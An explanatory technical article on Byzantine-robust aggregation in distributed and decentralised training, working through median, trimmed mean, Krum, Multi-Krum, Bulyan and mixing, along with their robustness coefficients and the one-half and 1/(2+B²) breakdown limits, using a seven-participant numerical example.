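# The limits of Byzantine-robust aggregation: how many adversaries it tolerates and why sparse networks lower the number

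## Joint training with participants who may lie

Byzantine-robust aggregation methods train one machine-learning model on many machines when some of them may send false information. Each machine uses its own data to work out how the model should change, and a formula combines these proposals into a single change. If the formula is a plain average, one false proposal can ruin the result. Since about 2017, researchers have therefore designed formulas that follow what most proposals support, and have proved that these work as long as the share of false proposals stays below a certain limit. That limit depends on how similar the honest proposals are and on whether one trusted machine sees every proposal. If no machine does, the limit also depends on which machines are linked to each other.

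### One round with a server

A model's parameters are a list of numbers, written as a vector θ. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of data, and the gradient of the loss is the vector pointing in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

Distributed gradient descent divides this work among n participants, where a participant (or node) is one machine or one user. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe the round in its standard form. A server sends the current θ to everyone. Each participant computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and sends that vector back, while the data themselves stay where they are, which is much of the appeal when they are private or too bulky to move. The server then feeds the n vectors into an aggregation rule F, a function that turns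 the vectors received into the one vector used for the update, and computes

θ_new = θ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

where the learning rate γ sets the length of the step. The next round starts from θ_new. In ordinary training F is simply the mean.

A Byzantine participant is one that may send any vector at all in place of its gradient. The name comes from a 1982 parable about generals besieging a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The usual threat model assumes strong adversaries. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume that Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that the others propose, and can work together. A Byzantine participant need not be malicious, since a stalled process or a skewed sample of data can also produce a bad vector. If a vector fails to arrive, the server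 in their model replaces it with zero.

The letter f is the designer's advance guess at the maximum number of Byzantine participants, and the true number may be lower. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) treats the corresponding share as prior knowledge, an estimate no smaller than the true share. The server is not told which participants are Byzantine. Training now aims to lower the average loss of the honest participants only, because fitting a lying participant's data makes no sense. The ideal vector for each round is therefore the mean of the honest gradients.

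### Why averaging fails

Suppose seven participants train a model with a single parameter, so each gradient is one number. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which have a mean of 1.03. The other two are Byzantine and send 100 each, which raises the mean of all seven to about 29.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter falls by about 2.9 in this round instead of the roughly 0.1 it would fall using only the honest gradients.

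A pair of 100s among numbers close to 1 would be easy to spot by eye. But the weakness goes deeper than large numbers. Blanchard and colleagues prove, in the first lemma of their paper, that a single Byzantine participant can make any fixed weighted average come out at exactly the value it wants. Let the rule be

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

with fixed weights, none of them zero, and let participant n be Byzantine. It picks a target U and sends

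Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Once the rule multiplies this vector by λₙ and adds the other terms, everything except U cancels. That is the whole proof.

For example, suppose one of the two Byzantine participants is left out, so that six participants remain, and the other wants the mean to be −1, which would push the parameter in the wrong direction. The honest numbers add up to 5.15. The attacker needs a total of −6, so it sends −11.15.

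Unequal weights, for instance in proportion to how much data each participant holds, do not stop the attack. The lemma already covers them, and an attacker with a small weight only has to send a larger vector. Keeping the honest gradients secret forces the attacker to guess their weighted sum, and the aggregate then misses U by exactly the error of the guess. But honest gradients usually lie near each other, so a Byzantine participant with some data of its own can guess quite well. Setting λₙ to zero would work, as Blanchard and colleagues note, but only if the server already knows whom to exclude.

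So a robust rule cannot be a fixed weighted average. The influence of each input has to depend on where the other inputs lie.

### What a better rule has to achieve

Most of the proposed replacements are majority-based rules, meaning aggregation rules whose output follows the values that most of their inputs support, with no other evidence of who is honest. The best known are the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. (Blanchard and colleagues use "majority-based" more narrowly, for a search through all groups of n − f vectors for the most compact one.) Some defences use outside evidence instead. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which a validator tries out contributions on small batches of data and checks whether the loss goes down. An update could pass or fail such a test regardless of what the other participants sent.

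If a rule uses only the inputs, its best possible accuracy depends on how closely the honest inputs agree. The honest spread measures this as the variance of the honest vectors around their mean. In the running example, the five honest numbers differ from their mean, 1.03, by between 0.03 and 0.27, and the honest spread is about 0.028.

Part of the spread is noise, because participants usually estimate their gradients from a small random sample of their data. The rest comes from heterogeneity, meaning differences between honest participants' data that make their gradients differ even without noise. Larger samples reduce only the noise. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derive this for linear regression in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. In their analysis, the error from noisy labels shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of fresh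 samples each participant draws per round, but a term for the differences between the participants' true models remains. Heterogeneity also makes attackers harder to identify, because the participant that sent 1.3 could be Byzantine or could just have unusual data.

Allouah and colleagues turn the honest spread into a yardstick for rules. They require that, for any n vectors and for every group S of n − f of them,

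‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (spread of S around x̄_S)

where x̄_S is the mean of the group. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, the worst-case ratio of a rule's squared error to the honest spread. The condition has to hold for every group because any of them might be the honest one. With seven inputs and f = 2 there are 21 groups of five, and 20 of them contain at least one of the 100s. Those 20 groups have such a large spread of their own that the condition is loose for them. The group that matters is the honest one, where a spread of 0.028 leaves little room for error.

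The plain mean fails the test because no finite κ bounds the ratio of its squared error to the honest spread. In the example, its squared error is about 800, or about 29,000 times the honest spread, and the ratio grows about a hundredfold if the two Byzantine participants send 1,000 instead of 100.

The breakdown point of a rule is the share of Byzantine participants at which its error is no longer bounded. A single Byzantine participant can make the mean's error unbounded, however many honest ones there are, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. The stricter definition in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) also requires the error below the breakdown point to shrink as the Byzantine share falls, and the rule to return the exact average when everyone is honest.

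### The same round without a server

A server that exchanges vectors with everyone can become a bottleneck. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that over slow connections a serverless method could run up to ten times faster than well-optimised training with a central node. There may also be no machine that all participants would trust as the server. In a recent large-scale example, described in *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Pluralis-8B for 40 days on 330 volunteered nodes. No central machine directed the training, although a gatekeeper still admitted the nodes.

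In the serverless form, every node keeps its own copy of the model. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues, 2026) describes a round with two steps. A node first averages its model with those sent by its neighbours, the nodes it is directly linked to. It then trains the result on its own data for one or more gradient steps. Nodes therefore usually send whole models rather than gradients. Each of the n nodes performs its own aggregation on a short list of inputs, so nobody ever combines all n vectors at once.

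The averaging step on its own goes by the name of gossip: each node repeatedly moves its value towards those of its neighbours. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write it as

x_i ← x_i − η · Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, w_ij is the weight of the link between them, and η is a step size. If all nodes are honest, the network hangs together and η is small enough, every node's value converges to the average of the starting values. The server's mean comes out in the end, only more slowly.

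How slowly this happens depends on the shape of the network. Most of the argument needs only three shapes, which can be drawn with seven nodes.

In a complete network, every node has a link to each of the other six, which makes 21 links. Each node receives everything the others send within one round and can compute what a server would have computed. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) therefore treats training with a server as a complete network, since the server puts every participant one step away from every other. Only the number of Byzantine participants then matters, not which participants they are.

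In a ring of seven nodes, each node is linked to the node on either side, which makes only seven links. Each node combines three values, its own and those of its two neighbors, and information from one node takes three rounds to reach the farthest nodes.

In a network with hubs, a few nodes have many links and most have very few. The extreme case with seven nodes is one hub linked to each of the other six, which have no links among themselves. *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data* (2025) uses 50 nodes, with a handful of hubs, and most of the other nodes often have a single link. Palmieri and colleagues show that if every node gives the same weight to each model it averages, a node's long-run influence is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. The hub in the seven-node case therefore has 7/19 of the total influence, or 37 per cent, compared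 with 14 per cent for any node in the ring or the complete network. Other weights, such as those Gabrielli and Tolomei use, can make influence equal, but a node's position still determines how soon its values reach the rest.

Plain averaging is no safer here than with a server, because Blanchard and colleagues' lemma applies to each node's average separately. If a node in the ring holds 1.0 and its neighbours send 0.95 and 100, its new value is about 34. In the next round it sends 34 to its honest neighbour, which then receives a badly wrong number from a node that has followed the protocol.

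Without a central server, a Byzantine node can also equivocate, which means sending different messages to different recipients in the same round. Gaucher and colleagues allow for this in their threat model.

### Four assumptions

When people say that a majority-based rule tolerates some share of adversaries, they usually mean in training with a server. Several unstated conditions hold in that setting, and each can fail independently of the others.

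1. A trusted server sees every input. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable, and suggest running copies of it on several machines where one might fail.

2. Honest inputs resemble each other. In the same paper the honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, so there is noise but no heterogeneity. Participants who train on their own users' data will rarely fit that description.

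3. Everyone receives the same message from a given sender. With a server this is trivially true, since each participant sends one vector to one recipient. Between peers nothing guarantees it unless the protocol adds some means of checking.

4. A majority of all participants is also a majority of those a node receives values from. In the running example five of the seven participants are honest, yet a node in a ring whose two neighbours are the Byzantine pair is outnumbered two to one. For this reason Gaucher and colleagues do not count Byzantine nodes across the whole network. They measure the weight of the Byzantine neighbours around each honest node, together with how well the honest nodes connect to one another.

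## How the main rules work and what is proved about them

Suppose for now that all four assumptions hold. Six majority-based rules recur in the literature on this setting: the coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. All except Bulyan can run on the running example, which has seven numbers (0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 100 and 100), f = 2 and an honest mean of 1.03.

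### Median and trimmed mean

The gradient of a model with d parameters has d coordinates. The coordinate-wise median sets each coordinate of its output to the middle value of that coordinate among the vectors received. The running example has only one coordinate, so the output is the median of the seven numbers, 1.1.

The two Byzantine participants cannot push the median above 1.1. If they both send very negative numbers instead, it falls to 0.95, and nothing else they send can take it lower. As long as f is below n/2, the median of each coordinate lies between two honest values or equals one of them. The server can compute it without knowing f, and the computation grows in proportion to d · n.

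The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values of each coordinate, deletes the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the rest:

[F(x₁, …, xₙ)]_k = (x₍f+1₎,k + … + x₍n−f₎,k) / (n − 2f)

where x₍j₎,k is the j-th smallest value of coordinate k. In the example it deletes 0.8, 0.95 and both 100s, and the average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 is about 1.13. The rule has to cut at least f values from each end because all the Byzantine values may lie on the same side. If the server cut only one from each end, a 100 would survive and the result would be 20.9. The price is that the rule always throws away at least f honest values as well. Sorting raises the cost to about d · n · log n.

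### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point y that minimises

‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖.

The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances to the inputs, so an input pulls on it harder the farther away it is. The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances without squaring them, so every input pulls equally hard. With a single coordinate, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 1.1 in the example. With more coordinates, it has no general formula, so the server has to approximate it.

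The geometric median is robust because it minimizes the sum of distances to all n vectors, and most of those vectors are honest. Suppose the output is already far from the honest vectors and moves one more unit away, towards the Byzantine ones. The distances to the f Byzantine vectors fall by at most f in total, while the distances to the n − f honest vectors rise by nearly n − f. The move therefore increases the sum by roughly n − 2f, so the minimum cannot be that far from the honest vectors. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to show that the geometric median lies no farther from the honest mean than 2/(n − 2f) times the sum of the honest vectors' own distances from that mean. The bound loosens as f approaches n/2 because n − 2f shrinks, and the same quantity appears in the denominator for the other rules.

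### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to return one of the vectors it receives. Two Byzantine participants working together can defeat an obvious way of choosing that vector, which is to pick the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one attacker sends 100, which pulls the mean away from the honest values, and the other sends 17.525, which is then exactly the mean of all seven numbers. The rule returns 17.525 because the mean minimises the total squared distance.

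Krum avoids this by ignoring vectors that are far away. The server

1. computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors,
2. adds up, for each vector, the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest others (this sum is the vector's score), and
3. returns the vector with the lowest score.

With n = 7 and f = 2, each score covers the three nearest inputs.

| Input | Three nearest | Squared distances | Score |
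|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.1525 |
| 0.95 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 0.0025 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 | 0.0475 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.0525 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.95, 1.3 | 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.04 | 0.0725 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.95 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.1225 | 0.2525 |
| 100 (each) | 100, 1.3, 1.1 | 0 + 9,741.69 + 9,781.21 | 19,522.90 |

Krum returns 0.95. It takes on the order of n² · (d + log n) operations, mostly to compute the pairwise distances. That is more than the median takes, but far less than a search for the most compact group of n − f vectors. With 100 participants and f = 10, Krum compares 4,950 pairs, while the search would check about 17 trillion groups.

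The two Byzantine participants can do more damage to Krum by each sending 1.3, the largest honest value, than by sending 100. There are then three inputs at 1.3, each with a score of 0 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.04, which is lower than the score of 0.0475 for 0.95. Krum therefore returns 1.3, and its error grows from 0.08 to 0.27, while the median is still 1.1. The attack does some damage, but only by matching a value that an honest participant sent.

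### Why Krum's choice stays near the honest vectors

The core of Blanchard and colleagues' proof is a general version of that observation. The easy case is when Krum returns an honest vector. For the case where it returns a Byzantine vector B, they compare B with any honest vector V.

1. B has the lowest score of all, so its score is no higher than V's.
2. V's score cannot be large. It leaves out the f + 1 vectors farthest from V. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far from V as any vector that counts towards the score. A Byzantine vector that does count therefore adds no more than the squared distance between two honest vectors.
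3. B's score covers n − f − 2 neighbours. At most f of them are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. B must be close to these, or its score would be higher than V's.

The third step needs at least one honest neighbour, so Krum requires n > 2f + 2. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller n would be enough.

Being close to honest vectors is only useful if those are close to the true gradient g. The proof assumes that honest gradients are independent draws around g, with an average noise variance of σ² per coordinate, and shows that Krum's expected output is within η · √d · σ of g, where

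η² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ].

For the step to go downhill on average, this distance has to be smaller than the length of g, so the theorem's second requirement is η · √d · σ < ‖g‖. This requirement is strict enough to exclude the running example, where η is about 7.3 and the honest numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.17, which makes the left side 1.22 while the gradient is only about 1.03. Krum still does well in that example when the attackers send 100.

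The condition gets harder to meet as the system grows. η rises from about 21 with 100 participants and f = 10 to about 157 with 1,000 participants and the same share of adversaries. Because of the factor √d, a model with more parameters must have less noise per coordinate, unless its gradient is also longer. If the noise in a single-example gradient has the same length as the gradient itself, each of the 100 participants would have to average at least 431 examples per round to meet the condition.

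Near the end of training the gradient approaches zero, so the condition must eventually fail. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem to mean that training reaches a nearly flat region, where the gradient's length is at most about η · √d · σ. Inside that region, Byzantine participants can disguise harmful updates as noise and steer the result.

### Multi-Krum and Bulyan

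Krum keeps one vector and discards the rest, whereas Multi-Krum averages m vectors. The name Multi-Krum covers two procedures. In the one that Blanchard and colleagues analyse, the server runs Krum, removes the selected vector from the list, and repeats until it has m vectors. This takes m times the computation of Krum, and their proof sketch requires n − m > 2f + 2 and a large enough n. The simpler procedure computes all scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) use the name for this simpler version in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, and report that practitioners tend to prefer it to plain Krum.

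With m = n − f = 5, single-pass Multi-Krum selects the five honest numbers in the running example and returns their average, 1.03. Against the copying attack, it averages the three 1.3s with 0.95 and 1.0 and returns 1.17. The error is 0.14, about half of Krum's.

Both versions share the weakness of using only total distance. In a model with a million parameters, where the noise in each coordinate of an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01, two honest gradients typically lie about 14 apart because a million small differences add up. A Byzantine participant could send a vector that equals the true gradient except in one coordinate, which is off by 10. That vector also lies about 14 from a typical honest gradient, so its score looks normal even though the error in that coordinate is a thousand times the usual noise.

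Bulyan combines Krum with the median to deal with vectors that have one extreme coordinate among many ordinary ones. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), it first uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 gradients. It then computes their coordinate-wise median and outputs the average of the n − 4f − 2 selected gradients closest to that median. The median step handles each coordinate separately, so the ordinary coordinates no longer mask the extreme one.

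Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. The selected group then has at least 2f + 1 members, so the honest ones outnumber any Byzantine ones that got through the first stage, and at least one gradient remains to average. With seven participants, Bulyan can handle only f = 1, and f = 2 would take eleven. With 100 participants, it tolerates up to f = 24, compared with 48 for Krum and 49 for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The extra protection does not relax the noise condition, since *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives Bulyan the same factor η as Krum.

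### How the error falls with more data

Blanchard and colleagues assume an endless supply of fresh data. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, ask how accurate the final model can be when each participant holds a fixed number of examples, s, all drawn from the same distribution. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), they bound the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension, the bounds are

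- trimmed mean: (f/n) / √s + 1 / √(n·s)
- median: (f/n) / √s + 1 / √(n·s) + 1/s
- any method whatsoever: at least (f/n) / √s + 1 / √(n·s)

The term 1/√(n·s) is ordinary sampling error, which would exist even if every participant were honest. The first term is the error that Byzantine participants add, and it equals the sampling error when f is about √n. With 100 participants, ten adversaries add roughly as much error as sampling does, and fewer than ten add less.

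No method can improve on the trimmed mean's rate. The median's rate has an extra term, which matters only when each participant holds fewer examples than there are participants. But the median needs no estimate of f, and its guarantee rests on milder assumptions about extreme gradients, requiring only that the gradient distribution not be too lopsided.

The guarantee for the median holds only if the Byzantine share plus a term of order √(d · log(n·s) / n) stays below one half. This requires several times as many participants as parameters, which is hardly ever the case for a neural network. Yin and colleagues' own test was far from meeting this condition. They split MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, among 40 machines and trained a classifier with thousands of parameters, while 5 per cent of the machines used false labels (a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8, and so on). Averaging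 reached an accuracy of 76.8 per cent, the median 87.2 and the trimmed mean 86.9, compared with 88.0 when every machine was honest. The median evidently can work where the theorem does not apply, at least against an attack this simple.

### One yardstick for all the rules

The robustness coefficient κ allows the rules to be compared without assumptions about how the honest vectors are distributed. It also appears directly in a bound on the result of training. Allouah and colleagues show that after enough rounds the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κ times a bound on the honest participants' heterogeneity, plus a term that vanishes as training continues.

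The table gives the proven upper bounds. The last two columns work them out for 100 participants.

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | f = 1 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Krum, Allouah and colleagues | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.06 | 6.75 |
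| Krum, Bareilles and colleagues | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 5.89 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum with m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f) | 1.33 | 2.62 |
| Floor for every rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Bulyan is missing because the constant in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, also written κ, measures tolerance to noise and is not comparable with the κ used here. The bounds for Krum apply to a version whose scores include one more neighbour than the 2017 version. This version needs only n > 2f, and it returns 1.0 instead of 0.95 in the running example.

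The trimmed mean's coefficient goes to zero as the Byzantine share does, while those of the median, the geometric median and Krum stay above a positive constant. For example, suppose 50 honest participants send −1 and 50 send +1, so that their mean is 0 and their spread is 1. If a single Byzantine participant sends +1, then 51 of the 101 inputs are +1, and all three rules return +1, with a squared error equal to the honest spread. The trimmed mean with f = 1 removes one value from each end and returns about 0.01.

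Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). In their proof, n − f inputs are 0 and f are 1. If the zeros are the honest group, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest group could instead consist of the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros, with Byzantine participants sending the other f zeros. The honest mean is then f/(n − f), and the squared error of the answer 0 is f/(n − 2f) times the honest spread. With seven participants and f = 2, the lower bound is 2/3. It grows without limit as f approaches n/2, beyond which no rule has a finite coefficient.

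The later analysis also relaxes Krum's noise condition. If honest gradients are independent draws around g, then with a coefficient of 6.75, Krum's expected output is within about 2.7 · √d · σ of g for 100 participants and f = 10. The bound in the 2017 proof was also proportional to √d, but its factor was 21 instead of 2.7 and grew with n.

### The 2026 bounds for Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof only for the repeated form and left single-pass Multi-Krum as an open problem. Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The new theorem covers any m up to n − f:

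κ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · min{ (√2 + 1)², ( (√(n − 2f) + √(2f))/√m + f/m )² }

The theorem is printed with "≥" instead of "≤", but the proof establishes an upper bound. For small m, the first expression is smaller, and Multi-Krum has the same bound as Krum. When there are few Byzantine participants, the second expression becomes smaller once m exceeds about 17 per cent of n, and the bound then falls as m grows.

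Bareilles and colleagues also derive lower bounds by looking for the most harmful inputs. In an example for Multi-Krum with 100 participants and f = 10, ten honest participants send −1, eighty send 0, and the ten Byzantine ones send slightly less than 1. The honest mean is −0.11. Multi-Krum with m = 90 discards the ten most remote inputs, which are the honest −1s, and returns about +0.11. The squared error is half the honest spread, or four times the floor. In general, this construction gives a squared error of 4f/(n − 2f) times the honest spread whenever n > 3f.

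So the true coefficient in this case is between 0.5 and 2.62 for Multi-Krum and between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum. The ranges overlap for every n and f because the upper bound for Multi-Krum is always above the lower bound for Krum. The theory is consistent with practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum but does not yet prove that it has the smaller coefficient. Exact values for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are also open problems, according to Bareilles and colleagues.

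### Mixing the inputs first

Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing, a preprocessing step that works with any of these rules. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself, and then applies the rule to the results. In the running example, the five nearest inputs to each honest number are the five honest numbers, so each honest number becomes 1.03. The two 100s become 40.68. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return exactly 1.03.

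Mixing helps less against the copying attack, and it doesn't help both rules. Krum returns 1.2 after mixing instead of 1.3, which cuts its squared error by about 60 per cent. The median gets slightly worse, moving from 1.1 to 1.13.

If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a new coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). This bound goes to zero as the Byzantine share does, even for rules such as Krum whose own coefficient does not. With 100 participants and f = 1, mixing lowers Krum's bound from 6.06 to 0.57. But because of the factor of 8, the bound at f = 10 is 6.89 with mixing and 6.75 without it, so the theorem doesn't establish that mixing helps there. For the trimmed mean, the bound is never lower with mixing.

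The gain was much clearer in experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and divided the digits very unevenly among the honest ones. They recorded each rule's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Mixing raised it from 10 per cent (the same as guessing) to 70 per cent for Krum, from 19 to 75 for the median, from 27 to 79 for the trimmed mean and from 58 to 75 for the geometric median. Without adversaries the accuracy was 98 per cent. Mixing did not always help, and against one attack it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92 per cent to 81. The trimmed mean did badly without mixing even though its coefficient κ was already of the best possible order, so a good worst-case κ is a poor guide to accuracy when honest data differ this much. Allouah and colleagues suspect that explaining the improvement would require an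 average-case analysis.

### What many dimensions cost

The median and the trimmed mean handle each coordinate separately, so they can combine values from different participants into a vector that nobody sent. Suppose three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate contains two zeros and a one, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The model stays the same even though every participant sent an update that would change it. The result is not even a weighted average of the three vectors, since the coordinates of any such average add up to 1.

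This does not make κ worse. The squared error and the honest spread are both sums over the coordinates, so a bound that holds for each coordinate holds for the whole vector, whatever the dimension. But the honest spread grows with the number of coordinates, and the permitted error grows with it. In the model with a million parameters and noise of 0.01 in each, if attackers shift every coordinate by 0.005, each shift is well within the noise, but together they produce an error of length 5.

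There is a large gap between what Yin and colleagues can guarantee and what might be possible. When the dependence on the number of parameters, d, is included, their bound for the trimmed mean multiplies the Byzantine term by d. Their bound for the median multiplies it by the overall noise in a gradient, which grows like √d in their linear-regression example. Their lower bound for all methods has no such factor in the Byzantine term, so for a million parameters the gap is a factor of a million for the trimmed mean and about a thousand for the median. They name the best achievable dependence on d as an open question, and note that methods that work better in high dimensions exist for data held in one place but do not carry over directly to distributed training. The amount of computation is a further obstacle. Allouah and colleagues stress that the computation for their mixing step grows only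 in proportion to d, which they say is not true of spectral methods, defences that analyse the directions in which the vectors vary.

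## With a trusted server: one half, and less when honest data differ

Bareilles and colleagues state that any aggregation rule can have a finite κ only if n > 2f, which is the one-half limit. The proof is short, and a variant of it gives the lower limit that applies when honest participants hold different data.

### Exchanging the roles

Suppose 50 of 100 participants send 0 and the other 50 send some nonzero vector z. The right answer is 0 if the first group is honest and z if the second group is. The server receives the same hundred vectors either way, so it returns the same output y. The distances from y to 0 and from y to z add up to at least ‖z‖, so in at least one case y is at least ‖z‖/2 away from the honest mean. This error can be arbitrarily large because z can be. The honest spread is zero in both cases, so multiplying it by any finite κ gives zero, which cannot bound the error.

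Randomizing the rule does not help, because its outputs have the same distribution in both cases. Its average error is still at least ‖z‖/2 in one of them.

More rounds of training do not help either. Suppose half of the participants have the loss ½‖θ‖² and the other half ½‖θ − z‖². The Byzantine half can follow the protocol and compute correct gradients of a loss it made up, so even after a thousand rounds the server cannot tell from its records which half is honest. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, credit the one-half limit for training to a 2021 paper by Liu, Gupta and Vaidya.

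Evidence from outside the inputs would break the tie. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) mentions methods that give each participant a trust score, typically using a clean dataset held by the server. The proof does not cover these methods, because the server then has information that distinguishes the two halves. The paper adds that in practice the server often has no such dataset.

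In the running example, four of the seven participants must be Byzantine to exceed one half. Suppose the participants who sent 1.1 and 1.3 join the attackers, and all four send 100. The honest numbers are then 0.8, 0.95 and 1.0, with a mean of about 0.92.

- The median is the fourth value in order, which is now 100.
- The trimmed mean with f = 2 averages 1.0, 100 and 100, and returns 67. With f = 3 it returns 100.
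- Krum with f = 2 gives each 100 a score of zero, because three others lie at the same point, and returns 100.
- Multi-Krum with m = 5 averages the four 100s with 1.0 and returns 80.2.

With only three 100s, against 0.8, 0.95, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is still 1.1. The 2017 version of Krum returns 100, because with f = 3 it scores each value by its distance to only two neighbours, and each 100 has two others at distance zero. The same attack works whenever n = 2f + 1. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether Krum is robust when n ≤ 2f + 2, and this example shows that their version fails at n = 2f + 1. The later version, which counts one more neighbour, returns 0.95.

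### How the error grows before the limit

The worst-case error grows well before adversaries make up half of the participants. For every rule, the worst-case squared error is at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance of the honest data. With 100 participants, this multiplier is 0.125 at f = 10, 0.97 at f = 33, 4.5 at f = 45 and 24.5 at f = 49. Taking square roots, the error can be about a third of the honest standard deviation at f = 10 and about five standard deviations at f = 49.

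In the construction that proves the lower bound, with f = 49, 51 participants send 0 and 49 send 1. The rule has to return 0, because those 51 may be all the honest participants. But the honest group could instead be the 49 who sent 1 and two who sent 0. Its mean would then be 0.96, so the rule would be off by 0.96.

When exactly one third of the participants are Byzantine, the floor equals 1, meaning the unavoidable squared error is as large as the honest spread. A single honest vector picked at random has the same squared error on average, so in the worst case the best possible rule does no better than using one random honest participant and ignoring everyone else. One third is not a tolerance limit with a trusted server, though. The one-third limit for training without a server comes from equivocation, and the shared number is a coincidence.

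These are worst cases, and the error on ordinary inputs can be much smaller. In the running example with two 100s, the median's squared error is about 0.18 times the honest spread, while the worst-case floor for seven participants and f = 2 is 0.67 times the spread.

### Measuring how much honest data differ

When honest participants hold different data, the spread of their gradients changes as the model's parameters θ change, so a result about training needs an assumption about the spread at every θ.

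The simplest assumption is that the spread of the honest gradients never exceeds some constant G². Allouah and colleagues use it for their convergence bound in *Fixing by Mixing*, but *Robust Distributed Learning* shows that it fails even for least-squares regression. Suppose two honest participants have one data point each, chosen so that the first has the loss ½θ² and the second has a constant loss of ½. Their gradients are θ and 0. The mean is θ/2 and the spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any constant once θ is large enough.

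In this example the spread always equals the square of the mean gradient. (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity is a weaker assumption that allows for such cases. Write ḡ(θ) for the mean of the honest gradients at θ, computed on all of their data so that there is no sampling noise. The condition is

spread of the honest gradients at θ ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ(θ)‖², for every θ.

The two-participant example satisfies it with G = 0 and B² = 1.

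G measures the disagreement that remains at the honest optimum. The mean gradient is zero there, but individual participants' gradients may still point in different directions because each participant's own best parameters lie elsewhere. B measures how fast the disagreement grows away from the optimum, which depends largely on differences in curvature. If all honest losses are bowls of the same shape with different lowest points, any two gradients differ by a constant vector, so the spread is the same everywhere and B can be zero. If some bowls are steep and others nearly flat, the steep ones produce much larger gradients far from the optimum, so B has to be large.

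For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give a value that always works, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest participant's loss and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of their average loss. If L_max is ten times μ, B² is 19. This value can be larger than necessary. For identical bowl-shaped losses, the formula gives 1, although 0 would be enough.

### The breakdown point falls to 1/(2 + B²)

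The main theorem of *Robust Distributed Learning* is that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for every problem satisfying the condition (with G above zero) once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). This threshold is one half for B² = 0, one third for B² = 1, one quarter for B² = 2 and one tenth for B² = 8.

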